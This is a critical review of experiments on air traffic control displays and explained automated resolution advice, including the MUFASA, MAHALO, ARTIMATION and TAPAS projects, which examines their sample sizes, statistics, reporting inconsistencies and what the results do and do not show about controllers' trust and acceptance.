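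Fourteen licensed controllers took part, with an average of 19.5 years' experience. Seven used ATL-Viz and seven used RAD-Viz, and everyone also used the standard display. Because of the pandemic, they worked on their own computers after watching a 20-minute training video. A follow-up paper, *Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts’ and Novices’ Decision-Making* (Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues, 2022), repeated the experiment with 45 students who knew nothing about air traffic control, and analysed the results of 38.

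Participants first answered 10 questions about a traffic situation with each display. The table gives the median number of errors and the median time for all 10 questions.

| Participants | Errors, new display | Errors, standard display | Time, new display | Time, standard display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 controllers, ATL-Viz | 0 | 4 | 262 s | 547 s |
| 7 controllers, RAD-Viz | 1 | 3 | 453 s | 652 s |
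| 20 students, ATL-Viz | 1.5 | 5 | 289 s | 457 s |
| 18 students, RAD-Viz | 1 | 4 | 265 s | 498 s |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the time saved by controllers with RAD-Viz (p = 0.063). But much of the gain comes from the choice of questions. One asked at what altitude a pair of aircraft would lose separation, which the new displays draw but users of the standard display must calculate. Another asked which aircraft needed the largest change of heading, and the standard display gives no information about that.

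The new displays' advantage shrank or disappeared on questions the standard display already answered. Controllers named the most urgent conflict faster with the standard display than with either new one. Of the ten questions, that one is probably the closest to a test of whether a display helps controllers find conflicts sooner. Students also found it easier to tell from the standard display whether two aircraft were meeting head-on or one was catching up with the other.

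### Conflicts hidden from the standard display

In the second part, participants resolved conflicts in moving traffic. Each scenario had 10 or 17 aircraft and the same five conflicts, ranging from an urgent one between a climbing and a descending aircraft to a distant one between two aircraft in level flight. Zohrevandi and colleagues rotated the traffic between displays and recorded when each participant first acted on each conflict.

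With 17 aircraft, controllers first acted on the most urgent conflict after a median of 7 seconds with ATL-Viz and 6 with RAD-Viz, compared with 22 and 20 seconds when the same groups used the standard display. For the least urgent conflict, RAD-Viz cut the median from 192 seconds to 103.

The gain on the least urgent conflict may be due more to the time range shown than to how the display draws altitude. Zohrevandi's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Real-Time Visual Analytics Interfaces to Strengthen Human-Automation Collaboration*, which includes both papers, explains that the standard display covered only the next 12 minutes. It showed two of the five conflicts in the scenario, so users had to extend the range by hand to see the rest. The new displays showed all five.

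The timings fit this explanation. In one of the paper's illustrations, a level pair like the least urgent one is 15 minutes from losing separation. If the pair in the experiment started equally far away, it would have entered the 12-minute range after 180 seconds. With the standard display, the controllers in the RAD-Viz group first acted on it after a median of 170 seconds in light traffic and 192 seconds in heavy traffic.

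The same limit could explain why 12 of the 38 students tried to move on to the next scenario with the standard display while the least urgent conflict was still unresolved. Six of them did so in both scenarios. None of the 12 tried to skip a conflict with the new displays. Zohrevandi and colleagues suggest that drawing time along a straight line makes distant conflicts easy to miss. A simpler possibility is that the students had resolved every conflict on the graph and the last one hadn't appeared yet. Most students also gave a wrong answer with the standard display when asked for the least urgent conflict, as one would expect if the graph had cut it off.

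A fairer comparison would give both displays the same time range. Until someone runs it, the skipped conflicts are good evidence for showing distant conflicts but only weakly support showing them on a clock face.

With the new displays, people responded to the most urgent conflict 13 to 15 seconds sooner, depending on the display and the traffic. This result is harder to dismiss, because that conflict was presumably within the 12 minutes. But the measure favoured the new displays. It counted moving the pointer over a symbol as a first action, and people had to do that to read the details. The standard graph didn't respond to the mouse, so a controller could study it for 15 seconds without anything being logged. Asking everyone to press a key on noticing a conflict would have avoided the problem.

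With the new displays, controllers started on the most urgent conflict earlier, but they didn't resolve conflicts significantly sooner, and their workload ratings didn't differ significantly. The study was too small to support Zohrevandi and colleagues' conclusion that the displays added neither workload nor time. With seven people per display, a difference would have to be about 1.25 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected.

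The comparison between the two new displays is easier to interpret, because they contain the same information and differ mainly in layout. Controllers using ATL-Viz generally resolved conflicts in order of urgency. Four of the seven using RAD-Viz did not, although three of those four had done so with the standard display. The number of students who did not follow this order rose from one with the standard display to six with RAD-Viz. One controller's comment suggests that this happened because a longer line normally means more time to react, but means less time on RAD-Viz.

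Strict order of urgency isn't always best, since a controller may sensibly resolve an easy conflict first. The researchers also judged the order from graphs of data from small groups, without a statistical test. Still, the result suggests that correct information in an awkward layout can lead people to the wrong aircraft.

### Whether the benefit depended on expertise

Zohrevandi and colleagues conclude that the benefits came more from the displays than from users' expertise. Both controllers and students understood the traffic better with the new displays, and both preferred giving instructions there to using the radar screen. The gains were also similar. In the table, the median number of errors fell by 4 for controllers and 3.5 for students with ATL-Viz, and by 2 for controllers and 3 for students with RAD-Viz.

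This supports the claim that people can benefit from these displays without a controller's training, but it doesn't show that expertise makes no difference to how much they benefit. The study compared controllers with students on each display separately and didn't test whether one group gained more than the other. With 7 controllers and 20 students, such a test would reliably detect a difference in average gains only if it were at least about 1.3 standard deviations.

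In the thesis, Zohrevandi draws a rather different conclusion from the simulation, arguing that the less expert people are, the more the display helps them to detect conflicts accurately and resolve them quickly. Students resolved several conflicts significantly faster with the new displays, whereas controllers didn't. But more than twice as many students as controllers used each display, so the same time saving could easily be significant for students and not for controllers. The claim about detection relies on the skipped conflicts, so it has the time-range problem already described.

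Students were also faster than controllers in absolute terms, answering the RAD-Viz questions in a median of 265 seconds, against 453 for controllers. This difference should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers had removed seven students for being slow, and the rest had passed a 17-question multiple-choice test on their training, which the controllers never took. Controllers also spent longer pointing at the symbols, perhaps because they were weighing up alternatives. The experiment counted any manoeuvre that removed the conflict as a solution and did not measure how good it was.

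### The vertical situation display

A vertical situation display is a more conventional way to draw altitude. It shows traffic from the side, with climbs and descents as sloping lines. In the earlier climbing example, a controller could see B's line rising towards A's level and judge whether B would get there too soon.

The main experiments with this display, by Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, concerned advice on resolving conflicts. They varied the display and the reliability of the advice independently and, as described earlier, found that the side view helped most when the advice first went wrong.

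One study reports that resolution advice improved performance by 13.7 per cent and cut workload by 46.4 per cent compared with manual work. Both figures measure the effect of having advice, so they don't show what the side-view display adds.

In an invented example, participants resolve 80 per cent of conflicts well by hand, 91 per cent with correct advice, and 92 per cent with correct advice and a side view. The advice adds 11 percentage points and the side view adds 1. When the advice is wrong, participants resolve 50 per cent well without the side view and 70 per cent with it, so the side view adds 20 points. A single average for advice plus side view would hide how much the side view's benefit depends on whether the advice is correct.

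Other traffic displays may work in the same way. In their review of earlier work, Zohrevandi and colleagues report that the solution space diagram helped controllers diagnose faults in automated advice. In another study, adding information to the diagram increased workload and clutter.

These results are encouraging for efforts to help controllers catch the software's mistakes, but they come from better pictures of the traffic, not explanations of the software. They also don't show that the side view helps people find conflicts, since anyone shown a proposed resolution already knows there is a conflict.

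### Displays that show the software's own assessment

Displays that reveal more of the software's own assessment have had much weaker tests. Zohrevandi built one that marks clusters of aircraft whose traffic pattern the software rates as complex. It also shows how much changing each aircraft's heading or speed would lower the rating. This comes closer to explaining a model, because the user can see what the rating depends on. But a complex cluster may contain no conflict.

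Three licensed controllers worked through one traffic scenario with and without the display. Without the display, they ranked the clusters differently, and some picked out aircraft that were close together on the radar screen but didn't form a complex pattern by the software's measure. With it, all three agreed with the software on which clusters were complex and how they ranked. Zohrevandi takes this as a sign that the display can improve understanding.

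It may have done, but the three could equally have deferred to the software. The study used the algorithm's own rating as the standard. Including a few deliberately wrong ratings would have helped to distinguish between these two possibilities.

The closest thing to a model explanation for conflicts is DLR's conflict-area display, which colours parts of the map by the share of simulated runs in which two aircraft come too close. Nöhren and colleagues consulted eight air traffic management scientists and two master's students about the display, but did not test whether it helps controllers detect conflicts. Two of the ten participants had controller qualifications, and only one was still working as a controller.

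In individual sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, participants saw a presentation and a demonstration, tried some example conflicts and rated 13 statements from 1 to 10. The general concept scored 8.2 on average and the maps 8.9. Six of the ten gave at least 8 when asked how often they would use the tool in making decisions, though most of them had never been qualified to make those decisions. The researchers didn't compare the tool with a plain warning or time how quickly anyone found a conflict.

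In the accuracy ratings, eight participants scored the realism of the calculations at 7 or more, although they could judge it only from the pictures. Nöhren and colleagues acknowledge that this probably reflects trust in the tool and doesn't confirm its precision. A good-looking map may therefore lead people to trust its predictions before anyone has checked them.

Raphaël Tuor's prototype simulator was meant for a study of trust and performance among controllers using probability density fields. It is unclear whether the study ever produced results, so the prototype provides no evidence yet on whether the fields help.

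Several participants in the DLR sessions objected to using green for the lowest risk, because people normally read green as safe. On this display, green covers every risk below 40 per cent. If the software gives 100 pairs of aircraft a 35 per cent chance of conflict and its estimates are accurate, about 35 of those pairs will be in conflict. A controller who leaves the green areas until last could find those conflicts later than with a plain warning, and a performance test should check for this.

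## Experiments on explained resolution advice: MAHALO

Controllers sometimes turn down safe resolution advice because they would have separated the aircraft differently. An explanation won't remove that difference and may make it easier to see. The MAHALO project tested explanations alongside advice that varied in how closely it matched controllers' own habits. It built on an earlier project, MUFASA, which had tested how much that match mattered.

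### MUFASA's disguised replays

Researchers would normally have to build software that solves conflicts as controllers do before they could test whether controllers would accept its advice. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) explains that the MUFASA team avoided this by using recordings of the controllers themselves.

Sixteen people from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part: 12 en-route controllers, three trainees at the end of their on-the-job training and one tower controller. In the first week they resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute scenarios. Three weeks later they worked the same traffic, rotated and with the entry and exit points renamed, and received proposals from what they believed was an automated aid. Half the proposals replayed the participant's own earlier solution, and the rest used a colleague's different but workable solution to the same conflict.

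Participants accepted 75.0 per cent of their own solutions and 56.6 per cent of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9. Both differences were statistically significant, and participants said they hadn't recognised the replays.

Busy traffic raised acceptance about as much as the match did. Participants accepted 74.6 per cent of proposals in the busier scenarios and 57.0 per cent in the quieter ones. Westin suspects that time pressure kept them from evaluating the advice fully, so they may have accepted some proposals for reasons that had little to do with agreement.

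Participants still rejected 64 of 256 replays of their own solutions (61 according to *MUFASA 2*, a TU Delft project page). Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated three possible reasons in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying*: controllers may be inconsistent, they may be biased against advice from software, or the display may change which solution they prefer.

Bias against software explained little. Five experienced controllers received advice that supposedly came from either a colleague or a machine. They slightly preferred the human adviser in questionnaires, but not in their simulator behaviour. Inconsistency is a more plausible explanation. Across repeated solutions to the same conflict, controllers were consistent about broad choices, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other, but not about whether to turn left or right or by how many degrees.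 A replay of a controller's earlier solution could therefore easily differ from what that controller would have done that day.

Nine trainees used two versions of the solution space diagram, a display that marks the headings that lead to a conflict. They understood the fuller version better and more often solved conflicts by changing speed when they used it. Replays recorded with the simpler version may therefore no longer have matched their preferences. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* reports that the trainees accepted their own solutions more often than other people's, but the difference was not significant.

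The researchers had told MUFASA's participants that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way. The experiment therefore can't show whether a close match also makes people accept bad advice. Westin warns that a close match could do this, because people may trust a system that imitates them regardless of how well it performs.

### MAHALO's advice and explanations

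MAHALO generated some of its advice with machine learning and added explanations. Westin and colleagues report that 34 controllers took part. After discarding faulty data from two, the researchers analysed data from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) gives the total as both 35 and 36. The software learned from 1,296 solutions, exactly the number expected from 36 people, so perhaps two left before the main experiment.

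Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, working through six scenarios six times each. Four to six weeks later, they returned for 18 runs with two of those scenarios. Each of the two appeared once with every combination of three kinds of advice and three amounts of explanation. An automated agent did the routine work, found the conflict and proposed a new heading for one aircraft.

Personal advice was meant to match what the controller receiving it had done before. The team wanted to train a neural network for each controller, but 36 solutions were too few for it to learn reliably. They instead looked for patterns in each controller's repeated solutions and built the personal advice from those. They had only six samples for each conflict, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far apart the two aircraft passed. If a controller's miss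 distances vary with a standard deviation of 2 miles, the average of six typically differs from that controller's true average by about 0.8 miles.

Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. In Italy, the network used only Italian data, and in Sweden it used data from both sites.

Optimised advice came from a program that learned by trial and reward to prevent losses of separation while keeping aircraft close to their routes. It did not use controllers' habits. The program adjusted an existing method in which other aircraft repel the one being steered and its destination attracts it. It mainly set how far apart the aircraft should pass and how early to act.

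At the lowest level of explanation, controllers saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added the solution space diagram, and the highest level added a text that included the software's target miss distance. The diagram shows traffic information, so only the text gave the goal of the advice, and it didn't include any measure of certainty.

The target distance could matter to a controller who normally leaves 9 miles between aircraft. A 15-degree turn might look reasonable as a line on the screen. If she then reads in the text that the aircraft will pass 6.6 miles apart, she may choose a slightly larger turn.

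Controllers could accept the suggested heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Only those in Sweden could reject the advice outright and work with the other aircraft. Bonelli, Borst and colleagues report in *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* that controllers rarely rejected advice outright in the first simulation, but that simulation was in Italy and, according to Westin and colleagues, had no reject button.

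After each response the simulator paused, and controllers rated how much they agreed with the advice, how closely it resembled their own solution and how well they understood the reason for it. The other four measures were acceptance, response time, workload and the difference in miss distance between the software's proposed solution and the controller's.

### Results in Italy and Sweden

Westin and colleagues analysed the two sites separately, because the optimised advice and the response options differed. No kind of advice did best throughout.

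| Site and conflict angle | Miss distance sought by the optimised advice | Agreement ratings | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 miles | Optimised above personal and group | Controllers changed the miss distance least with optimised advice (0.54 miles, against 1.62 for personal and 1.52 for group) |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 miles | No overall difference, but an interaction with explanation | Workload differed between kinds of advice (p = 0.044) |
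| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised above group | Controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice (p = 0.003) |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 miles | Personal and group above optimised | Controllers changed the miss distance most with optimised advice |

The workload result is weak. Ratings were higher with optimised advice than with personal advice, but even that difference was not significant when Westin and colleagues compared the two directly (p = 0.072).

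The first row shows that when controllers in Italy saw only the heading line, they rated the personal advice as less like their own preferred solution than the optimised advice. The personal advice should have scored highest on that question, since it was built to resemble each controller's habits. Either the personal models did not capture what controllers cared about, or controllers no longer preferred what they had done six weeks earlier.

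The optimised advice in Italy may also have been attractive because it came early, 20 seconds into the run, and needed a turn of only about 15 degrees. Most personal advice came later and asked for a larger turn. The optimised advice was different in Sweden because the team had given the program different options there. It came after 96 to 114 seconds and aimed for more than twice the minimum separation.

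Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable. The Swedish results give some support for this, since agreement was highest or joint highest for personal advice in both scenarios, but the Italian results don't. MUFASA is better evidence for the effect of matching advice to the controller, because its replays reproduced what the controllers had actually done.

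Westin and colleagues found no main effect of explanation, although they had expected fuller explanations to improve controllers' responses. If anything, responses tended to get worse. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* summarises the result as no strong effect.

The experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It could reliably detect a difference between two displays only if the difference was at least about 0.7 standard deviations in Italy and 0.8 in Sweden. For acceptance, similarity and understanding, the test compared all nine combinations of advice and explanation at once, so a significant result could come from the advice, the explanation or both. The paper's follow-up comparisons are all between kinds of advice.

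By the later runs, controllers probably also had a firm view of how to resolve the two repeated conflicts, so an explanation could add less. None of the seven measures shows whether they read the text.

Explanation did affect agreement in one scenario, the 134-degree conflict in Italy (p = 0.011). As the amount of explanation increased, agreement rose for group advice and fell for personal and optimised advice. This may be a chance finding. With four measures, two sites and two scenarios, there were 16 chances to find such an interaction. If no real interactions existed and the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would occur about one time in six.

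### Explanation and disagreement

Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped controllers notice when they disagreed with the software. A controller who knows the target distance can compare it with the margin she prefers, and the closer the two are, the more reason she has to accept the advice rather than change it. On this view, lower acceptance can be a good outcome, because the controller is making a better-informed choice. The CORDIS summary goes further and suggests that an explanation should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of poor advice.

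To examine this, the researchers split the controllers at each site in half by how close their usual separation was to the target of the optimised advice. The two halves differed on 11 comparisons. In ten of them, the controllers closer to the target responded more favourably, for example by accepting the advice more readily or changing it less.

There were up to 84 such comparisons (seven measures, three amounts of explanation and four combinations of site and scenario). About four would look significant by chance, and about two of those would favour the closer group, well below the ten found. The measures are related, so one unusual group could produce several of the ten, but it is reasonable to think that preferred separation affects how controllers respond to advice.

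The evidence that explanation strengthens this effect is weaker. Six of the ten differences appeared with the fullest explanation, one with the diagram alone and three with only the heading line. This pattern loosely fits the suggestion, but the researchers don't report a test of whether the gap between the groups grew as explanation was added. With groups of seven or nine people, a gap can easily be significant at one level of explanation and not at the next, even if its size barely changes.

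The 68-degree conflict in Italy comes closest to the predicted pattern. When controllers saw only the heading line, those whose usual separation was further from the 6.6-mile target agreed with the optimised advice more than the others (p = 0.031). With the text, the order reversed, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.094). The first group's usual separation differed from the target by more than 2.5 miles. Separation that far below the target would break the minimum, so these controllers must generally have preferred to leave more than 9 miles. They may have liked the small turn until they read how close the aircraft would pass.

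Other results fit less well. In the Italian scenario that showed the interaction, agreement with personal advice fell as explanation increased. Personal advice aimed for a distance based on the controller's own solutions, so explaining it should have revealed little disagreement. Poor personal models could account for the drop, but in that case the experiment didn't compare matched and unmatched advice as intended.

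The understanding ratings also don't show that explanation improved controllers' grasp of the advice. In Sweden's 134-degree scenario, the middle half of the ratings for optimised advice ran from 3.8 to 6 with only the heading line and from 3 to 5.3 with the text, on a scale that ends at 6. But the question asked whether controllers understood *why* the software had suggested the solution. A controller could read that the target was 10.5 miles and know that she disagreed, yet still not understand why it was so large.

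Some controllers could apparently judge the advice without being told the target. In the same scenario, the group with closer margins already rated the optimised advice as more like their own when they saw only the line. SectorX also has a tool for checking the separation between two aircraft. If controllers had it in every run, they could look up roughly what the text would tell them.

In that scenario, changing the advice was probably sensible. With the fullest explanation, both groups reduced the separation, by a median of 1.05 miles in the closer group and 3.24 in the further one. Taking 3.24 miles off a target of 10.5 leaves about 7.3, well above the minimum, and would usually mean a smaller detour. The program was supposed to keep detours small, so these controllers may have improved on its advice by that standard. But Westin and colleagues name this scenario as an exception to their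 general finding that the further group responded less favourably as explanation increased. The result is clearer evidence for letting controllers edit advice than for explaining it.

Cocchioni and colleagues go further in their guidelines than these results allow. They write that personal advice with little explanation brought the greatest benefit, and that explanation isn't needed as long as the system is "doing the right thing". But a controller in live traffic doesn't know beforehand whether it is, and an explanation is one way to find out. They also write that advice based on group preferences has no added benefit, but in one Swedish scenario controllers agreed with group advice significantly more than with optimised advice.

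### Safe advice and missing trust ratings

Westin and colleagues don't report any unsafe advice, such as a proposal that led to a loss of separation or created a conflict with a third aircraft, and they didn't deliberately add errors to the advice. The optimised advice had target separations of 6.6 to 10.7 miles, all above the 5-mile minimum. They don't list the distances for the other two kinds of advice.

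The experiment included no bad advice, so it can't test whether explanation lowers acceptance for good reasons. A controller who changed a 6.6-mile pass to 9 miles was following a preference, so her choice couldn't be scored as right or wrong. The CORDIS summary rightly presents the point about poor advice as a thought experiment.

Even the preference for larger margins may reflect good judgement that brought no benefit in the simulator. MAHALO's *Project Deliverables* explains that SectorX can simulate detailed winds and slow pilot responses, but the team left out some of its features to keep the experiment controlled. If aircraft fly almost exactly as predicted, 6.6 miles is ample, but in live traffic a controller who asks for 9 may be allowing for errors that the software doesn't account for.

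Cocchioni and colleagues report the opposite problem in guidelines based on both MAHALO and ARTIMATION. Users rejected some valid solutions simply because these didn't match their own way of working, and the guidelines warn that assessing such advice might increase workload. Lower acceptance can therefore result from users rejecting valid advice or catching a mistake, and MAHALO's acceptance measure doesn't separate the two.

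The advice may also have caused some disagreement because every proposal turned only one aircraft, while some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. According to the CORDIS summary, such advice can steer people towards one way of solving the conflict. It can also add work, because the controller has to compare the proposal with her own plan.

Trust was not among the seven measures. Bonelli and colleagues describe a 13-item questionnaire at the end of the session that included trust, but the main paper reports no results from it. Even if it did, a single rating after 18 runs would cover all the advice and explanations together. Whether controllers accepted the advice is a poor substitute for a trust rating because, as Bonelli and colleagues note, controllers short of time may accept advice they disagree with.

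Some descriptions of the project suggest more advanced personalisation than the experiment tested. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded the project, describes a deep-learning system trained on controllers' performance, strategies and physiological data. In the experiment, the researchers based personal advice on their own analysis of a few repeated solutions, so the mixed results are weak evidence of what a network with enough data might achieve.

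Because the automated agent found every conflict, MAHALO provides no evidence on whether explanations help with detection. A follow-up could use the same displays to test advice properly by making some proposals aim for a miss distance of 4 miles. A heading that leaves 4 miles might look much like one that leaves 6 on the screen, but the diagram would mark it as a conflict and the text would state the distance. If explanations work as Westin and colleagues suggest, controllers should reject more of the unsafe proposals and still accept the sound ones.

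## Experiments on explained resolution advice: ARTIMATION and TAPAS

In MAHALO, controllers responded to advice while simulated traffic moved across the screen. ARTIMATION simplified the task further by showing participants a short video of the traffic and then giving them up to a minute to study the software's advice. TAPAS, a Spanish-led project, instead put its software next to controllers' radar screens in running simulations. Both projects concluded that controllers short of time often don't want explanations. They based this mostly on what people said, because neither measured how explanations changed the quality of controllers' decisions.

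### ARTIMATION's task

The tests took place at ENAC in Toulouse between July and October 2022, according to CORDIS. The 21 participants were 11 experts, with an average of 15 years' operational experience, and 10 students about to leave for their first control centre. Seven of the experts were instructors and four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. The abstract of *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, lists 10 experts and 11 students, but the paper's methods section lists 11 experts and 10 students, as does the later journal paper by Cartocci and colleagues.

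Each scenario began with a 45-second video of traffic that contained a conflict. The software's solution then appeared for up to a minute, and participants could move on after 30 seconds. Finally, they drew the solution they would choose themselves and answered questions about the software's solution.

The 2024 report compares the three displays described earlier: the heatmap, the storyboard and the "black box", which shows only the genetic algorithm's solution. The journal paper covers only the black box and the heatmap.

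On the heatmap, green marks changes of route that keep aircraft more than 7 miles apart, and red marks those that don't. A route that passes another aircraft at 6 miles therefore appears red, although it meets the usual 5-mile minimum. A controller who took red to mean a predicted loss of separation would reject some safe routes.

Participants did not have to find conflicts or control traffic. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on speed, accuracy or errors. The participants' drawings might have provided some, such as how often they copied the software's solution and whether their own solutions would have kept the aircraft apart, but neither paper reports such a score.

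The two papers also describe the amount of data differently. In the 2024 report, participants saw three scenarios with each display, one warm-up and two that counted. In the journal paper, they saw one warm-up and one that counted. With only one scenario counting per display, a participant's result depends heavily on how well that scenario suited them. Rotating scenarios between displays keeps this from favouring one display overall, but it leaves a lot of noise.

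Cocchioni and colleagues call the simulation low-fidelity, while Cartocci and colleagues call the simulator high-fidelity. Both descriptions are fair, because the working position was realistic but participants used it to watch a video.

### EEG and questionnaire results

Cartocci and colleagues tested whether the heatmap changed four measures compared with the black box, and whether experts differed from students.

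| Measure | Heatmap against black box | Experts against students |
|---|---|---|
| Workload from EEG | F(1,19) = 5.22, p = 0.034 | p = 0.454 |
| Willingness to use the tool | F(1,19) = 4.45, p = 0.048 | p = 0.002 |
| Expected effect on work performance | F(1,19) = 0.26, p = 0.620 | p < 0.001 |
| Acceptance from EEG | F(1,19) = 3.70, p = 0.070 | p = 0.094 |

They report lower workload and greater willingness to use the tool with the heatmap than with the black box, but participants didn't expect the heatmap version to improve their work any more. Students were more willing than experts to use either version and expected more benefit.

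The workload measure compares theta activity at the front of the head with alpha activity further back. The acceptance measure compares alpha activity on the right and left sides of the front of the head, on the theory that the left side is more active when something attracts a person.

Several of the printed effect sizes are wrong. The paper labels them partial eta squared, which is the variation due to an effect as a share of that variation plus the relevant error:

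partial η² = SS(effect) / [SS(effect) + SS(error)]

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. For workload, the paper's table gives an SS of 0.313 for the display and 1.139 for the error, so partial eta squared is 0.313/1.452, or 0.216, instead of the printed 0.016. For willingness to use, the correct value is 0.190 instead of 0.072. The effect sizes for the differences between experts and students are also larger than printed, at 0.410 instead of 0.251 for willingness to use and 0.458 instead of 0.366 for expected work performance. The values for EEG acceptance are correct.

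The wrong values match ordinary eta squared, which divides by the total variation in the data. The workload effect then looks tiny because about 90 per cent of the variation in the index came from differences between people in the same group. Each person used both displays, so those differences don't affect the comparison, and the F and p values remain valid.

Correcting the effect sizes doesn't make the findings more secure. The workload difference is about 0.50 standard deviations of the participants' difference scores, and with 21 people an effect below about 0.46 would not have been significant. The effect on willingness to use is only just above that threshold. With four measures, Holm's method would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125, so neither result would be significant.

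The workload index may have been lower because the heatmap made the solution clearer, but it could also have been lower because participants studied the solution less closely or because of the extra colour on the screen. A record of correct and incorrect decisions would have helped tell these possibilities apart. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such tools could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but the experiment did not measure either effect.

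### Conflicting results on willingness to use

The journal paper's "willingness to use" combines participants' ratings of whether they would want the tool in future and how much they liked its interface. The 2024 report calls the same combination "acceptability" and gives the opposite result. According to Hurter and colleagues, participants rated the black box significantly above the heatmap (p = 0.033). When the groups were analysed separately, the experts did the same (p = 0.021), but the students showed no significant difference between displays.

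Leaving the storyboard out of the journal paper can't explain this, because removing a third display doesn't change which of the other two has the higher average. The number of scenarios shouldn't matter either, since participants rated these statements once per display.

Results from the first nine experts make the journal paper's version look less likely. In their 2022 interim paper, Hurter and colleagues give average scores out of 5 for each statement. The black box scored 3.22 for future use and 3.78 for liking the interface, while the heatmap scored 2.33 and 2.67, so the black box led by an average of 1 point. If these nine were among the 21, the other 12 people would have had to prefer the heatmap by more than 0.75 points on average to put it ahead overall. Ten of those 12 were students, and the 2024 report found no clear preference among them.

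An F-test shows how large a difference is but not its direction. The two papers may therefore have reported the same difference, with one describing it backwards. The journal paper plots its ratings but gives no averages. The project has put its data in a public repository, so another team could check the direction. Until one does, ARTIMATION is poor evidence that explanations make controllers more willing to use a tool.

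### Interviews and stated understanding

Participants' answers in the 2024 report also favour the black box. The first two rows of the table show how they rated their understanding of how the software generated its advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. The other rows show which display they preferred.

| | Black box | Heatmap | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, experts | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
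| Understanding, students | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Preferred by experts | 11 of 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Preferred by students | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

On average, both groups rated their understanding of where the advice came from lower as the display explained more, though the experts' ratings didn't differ significantly between displays. An explanation should at least make people feel that they understand this, but the black box may have seemed easier to understand because it showed so little. People can also overrate their understanding of a simple picture, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone could predict what the algorithm would do next.

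Experts liked the black box because it resembled tools they knew and let them decide faster. They worried that the heatmap would hide other information on the radar screen, and found it hard to tell which coloured area belonged to which aircraft. They wanted red kept for situations that need immediate action. One of the first nine said that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool", whereas participants had been given at least 30 seconds.

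Some students liked the heatmap's colours and the freedom to work out their own route. The heatmap also showed where else an aircraft could go, which could help them avoid bad weather that the algorithm hadn't considered. Most participants thought advice was unnecessary for conflicts between two aircraft and more useful for those involving three or more. But the heatmap became harder to read, and so less practical, as conflicts became more complicated.

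Experienced controllers also objected to the advice itself. They sometimes move several aircraft a little so that no single flight loses much time, whereas the genetic algorithm tended to move fewer. Its scoring encourages this by penalising every extra turn. The heatmap shows where the aircraft could go but not this penalty, so a line of text such as "fewest instructions" might have explained more.

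Experts compared each proposal with their own plan and expected theirs to be better. Students considered the two equally good, and were more likely than experts to say that a mismatch made them doubt their own solution. That doubt might be appropriate for someone with little experience, or it might lead them to abandon a good plan for a bad one. The experiment can't show which, because it included no deliberately bad advice.

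The trust ratings are inconclusive. Among the nine experts in the interim paper, the mean trust rating was 3.22 for the heatmap and 2.89 for the black box, a total difference of three points across all nine people. Hurter and colleagues concluded that more explanation increased trust, but in the full sample trust didn't differ significantly between displays. Students trusted the advice more than experts did (p = 0.009).

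Among experts, the EEG measure of acceptance tended to be higher for the storyboard than for the black box (p = 0.088), although all 11 said they preferred the black box. The researchers suggest that the measure captured an immediate reaction, before the experts thought about using the tool at work, but chance is a simpler explanation. Even if the reaction was real, an experienced controller's considered view of what would work in a busy sector seems the better guide.

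Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are "not always necessary" and advise against them when controllers have to decide quickly. The interviews reasonably support this. Their conclusion also lists improved trust and performance among the project's outcomes, but their comparison of displays provides no support for either.

### TAPAS's flow management trial

TAPAS (Towards an Automated and exPlainable ATM System) tested software for two jobs with very different time limits. One is flow management, in which staff plan the next day's traffic so that no sector gets more flights than it can handle. The other is detecting and resolving conflicts. Valle, Lema and colleagues report a three-day simulation for each in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*.

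Both trials used three levels of automation. At the first two, people start every action, with more support from the software at the second level than at the first. At the third, the software acts by itself and people monitor it. The participants included trainers, industry representatives and controllers from ENAIRE, which runs Spain's air traffic control, according to CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*. Valle and colleagues don't say how many took part.

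The researchers watched participants at work, interviewed them, and gave them questionnaires on workload, situation awareness and the automation. The project's official summary on CORDIS also mentions checks against objective criteria, but Valle and colleagues report no questionnaire scores, response times or error counts, so their findings are descriptions of what participants said and did.

The flow management software treats every flight as a separate decision-maker. At each 10-minute step of a simulated day, a neural network decides whether to extend a flight's ground delay by up to 10 minutes. A decision tree is trained to copy the network's decisions, and the display uses the tree to give reasons for and against each decision. These reasons are faithful only to the extent that the tree matches the network, and Valle and colleagues don't report how often the two agree.

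Participants considered the explanations appropriate, though sometimes hard to access. During normal work, they didn't need to see each step the algorithm took to reach its solution, but they thought this might help in training and certification. They would rather have seen the effect on each sector than on each flight, along with totals such as the delay saved. At the second level of automation, they could only accept or reject the software's plan as a whole, which was a practical problem.

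They thought the third level was feasible without much explanation. Flow managers already rely on CASA, a EUROCONTROL algorithm that allocates delays automatically. They can't see how it works, but they trust it because it solves the problem, so trust doesn't always require an explanation. However, flow managers had years to develop that trust, while participants had one day of training with the new software and two days of trials.

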